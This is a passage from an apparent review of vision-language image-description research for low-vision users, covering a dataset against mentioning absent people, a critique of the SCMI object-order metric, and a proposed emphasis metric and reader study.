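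The habit of mentioning absent people is fairly easy to train away. Madinei and colleagues had eight models describe photographs without people twice, once as usual and once with an instruction not to mention anyone, and then judge their own pairs of descriptions. They kept the pairs for which a model gave the same verdict whichever description came first, cleaned and balanced them, and added some photographs with people to make NOBODY, a dataset of 5,844 pairs. After training on it, the 22 models mentioned absent people in about 10% of descriptions and still mentioned nearly all the visible ones. Removing a person also changed their descriptions more than it did before training, which supports the explanation of the original result. In a further study of Qwen3-VL-8B, each of the twenty human judges preferred the trained model's descriptions on average.

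### A score for the order of objects

For someone who is crossing a road and listening to a description through an earpiece, the order of the information can matter as much as the content. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Focus Where It Counts*, built a model for people with low vision, Salience-LLaVA, that is meant to mention objects in order of importance. They also proposed a metric for this, the Salience Coherent Match Index (SCMI). If $W_{\text{gt}}$ is a list of objects ranked by importance and $W_{\text{pred}}$ is the sequence of words in the description, then

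$$\text{SCMI} = \frac{|\text{LCS}(W_{\text{gt}}, W_{\text{pred}})|}{|W_{\text{gt}}|},$$

where LCS is the longest common subsequence, the longest series of objects that appears in the same order in both. Other words may come between them. Suppose the ranking is crosswalk, traffic light, people, bicycle. A description that mentions them in the order people, crosswalk, traffic light, bicycle scores 3/4, because three of the four are in the right order. So does a description that leaves out the people and has the other three in order. SCMI therefore mixes omissions with errors of order.

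A second version of the metric also accepts related words, such as "sofa" for "couch". The table shows results for both versions on three collections of photographs, with exact matching first. Liang and colleagues gave Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 two worked examples and told them to start with the most important object.

| Model | COCO | Flickr | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.36 / 0.28 | 0.38 / 0.27 | 0.40 / 0.43 |
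| LLaVA trained on the ordered descriptions | 0.51 / 0.58 | 0.73 / 0.80 | 0.60 / 0.49 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.25 / 0.31 | 0.35 / 0.45 | 0.41 / 0.50 |
| Qwen3.6 | 0.50 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.63 / 0.69 |
| WalkVLM, made for visually impaired pedestrians | 0.53 / 0.60 | 0.68 / 0.76 | 0.69 / 0.79 |
| Salience-LLaVA | 0.60 / 0.63 | 0.79 / 0.83 | 0.71 / 0.79 |

Salience-LLaVA scores highest or ties for first everywhere, but most of its gain over the original LLaVA also appears when LLaVA is trained on the same descriptions without the salience component. It is also hard to explain why the second version of the score is lower than the first for LLaVA on COCO and Flickr and for the trained LLaVA on VizWiz, since accepting more words as matches can only lengthen the common subsequence.

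A more serious problem is that the objects in the test images were ranked by QAGNet, a model trained on records of where people look. Salience-LLaVA receives QAGNet's features as input, so it has some of the information behind the rankings it is scored against. When Liang and colleagues replaced QAGNet in Salience-LLaVA with two other salience models, SCMI on COCO fell from 0.60 to 0.57. They concluded that the replacements follow human priorities less well, but one would expect QAGNet to do best against its own rankings.

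Liang and colleagues compared their rankings with the judgments of four men with low vision, who each picked the three most important objects in 30 images. Agreement was good (a Cohen's kappa of 0.70), though the participants had a description by GPT-5 and a list of candidate objects to help them. People also do not always look at the things a pedestrian needs to hear about. Liang and colleagues mention uneven kerbs as a danger that models miss, but the COCO object labels they ranked do not include kerbs.

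They also tried the model on camera glasses. SCMI was 0.14 with exact matching and 0.56 with related words, compared with 0.07 and 0.20 for the original LLaVA. They attribute the low exact score to the camera's limited resolution, which made the model use vaguer words such as "vehicle" for a car. In a pilot where two participants chose the three most important objects themselves, SCMI with related words was 0.64.

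### What would a score for emphasis need?

SCMI can distinguish description A from description C. Suppose people rank the objects in the street as cyclist, car, woman, traffic light and asphalt. Description A mentions them in that order and scores 1. Description C begins with the traffic light and the asphalt and ends with the cyclist, so at most two of the five objects are in the right order, and it scores 0.4. Description B scores 0.2.

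But SCMI doesn't account for anything that isn't on the ranked list. If A began with "The sky is overcast. There is a sign reading BAKERY, a striped awning and a tree," it would still score 1, although a listener would hear sixteen words before learning about the cyclist. SCMI also treats every displacement alike. Moving the cyclist to the end of A would lower its score by 0.2, and so would moving the asphalt to the beginning.

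Search engines face a similar problem, because a useful result is worth less on the second page than at the top of the first. A standard measure for them combines the value of each result with its position, and it can be adapted to descriptions. Let $w_i$ be the importance weight of fact $i$ and $r_i$ its place in the order of mention. A description then earns

$$E = \frac{1}{E_{\max}} \sum_{i\ \text{stated}} \frac{w_i}{\log_2(r_i+1)},$$

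where $E_{\max}$ is the total for a description that states every fact, the most important first. With a weight of 3 for the cyclist, the dented car and the woman and 1 for each of the other seven facts, A scores 0.82, C 0.63 and B 0.41. With equal weights, A and C would tie again, because each states five facts and it wouldn't matter which came first. Order therefore has to be combined with importance before it can register emphasis.

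A description can emphasize an item by giving it more words, as well as by mentioning it early. Word counts don't help to separate A from C, because 18 of A's 28 words and 16 of C's 26 concern the cyclist, the car and the woman. They would help with a longer text that mentions the cyclist in its first sentence and then devotes two paragraphs to the shop front. However, counting words risks rewarding repetition.

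Grammar does separate A from C. In A, the cyclist is the subject of a main clause, and the next sentence refers back to him twice. In C, he is the object of the preposition "beside", and a participle phrase, which is a reduced subordinate clause, describes him as lying on the road. Madinei and colleagues' analysis shows that a parser can detect this difference, though longer sentences would need more checking.

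All of these measurements also need to be compared with a human ranking made for the description's intended purpose. The table shows what existing methods provide.

| Method | Order of mention | Share of words | Grammatical role | Ranking of importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item recall, weighted or not | No | No | No | Only through the weights |
| CSS | No | No | No | From people's descriptions |
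| SCMI | Yes, for ranked objects | No | No | From a model trained on gaze |
| The grammatical analysis by Madinei and colleagues | No | No | Yes, for people only | None |

PAGER's training reward also accounts for position in the text, but to reduce errors and filler in later parts, not to bring the main subject forward. Human votes such as those in CapArena may reflect emphasis, but they don't measure it separately.

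Nobody has established how much each part of emphasis matters to readers. Pairs like A and C could show this, because they contain the same facts in about the same number of words. Researchers could let people read each description once, at normal speed, and then ask what happened in the street. If readers of C missed the accident more often than readers of A, the difference would measure the effect of mentioning it last. Other pairs could keep the order fixed and change only the grammar, or only the number of words about the cyclist.
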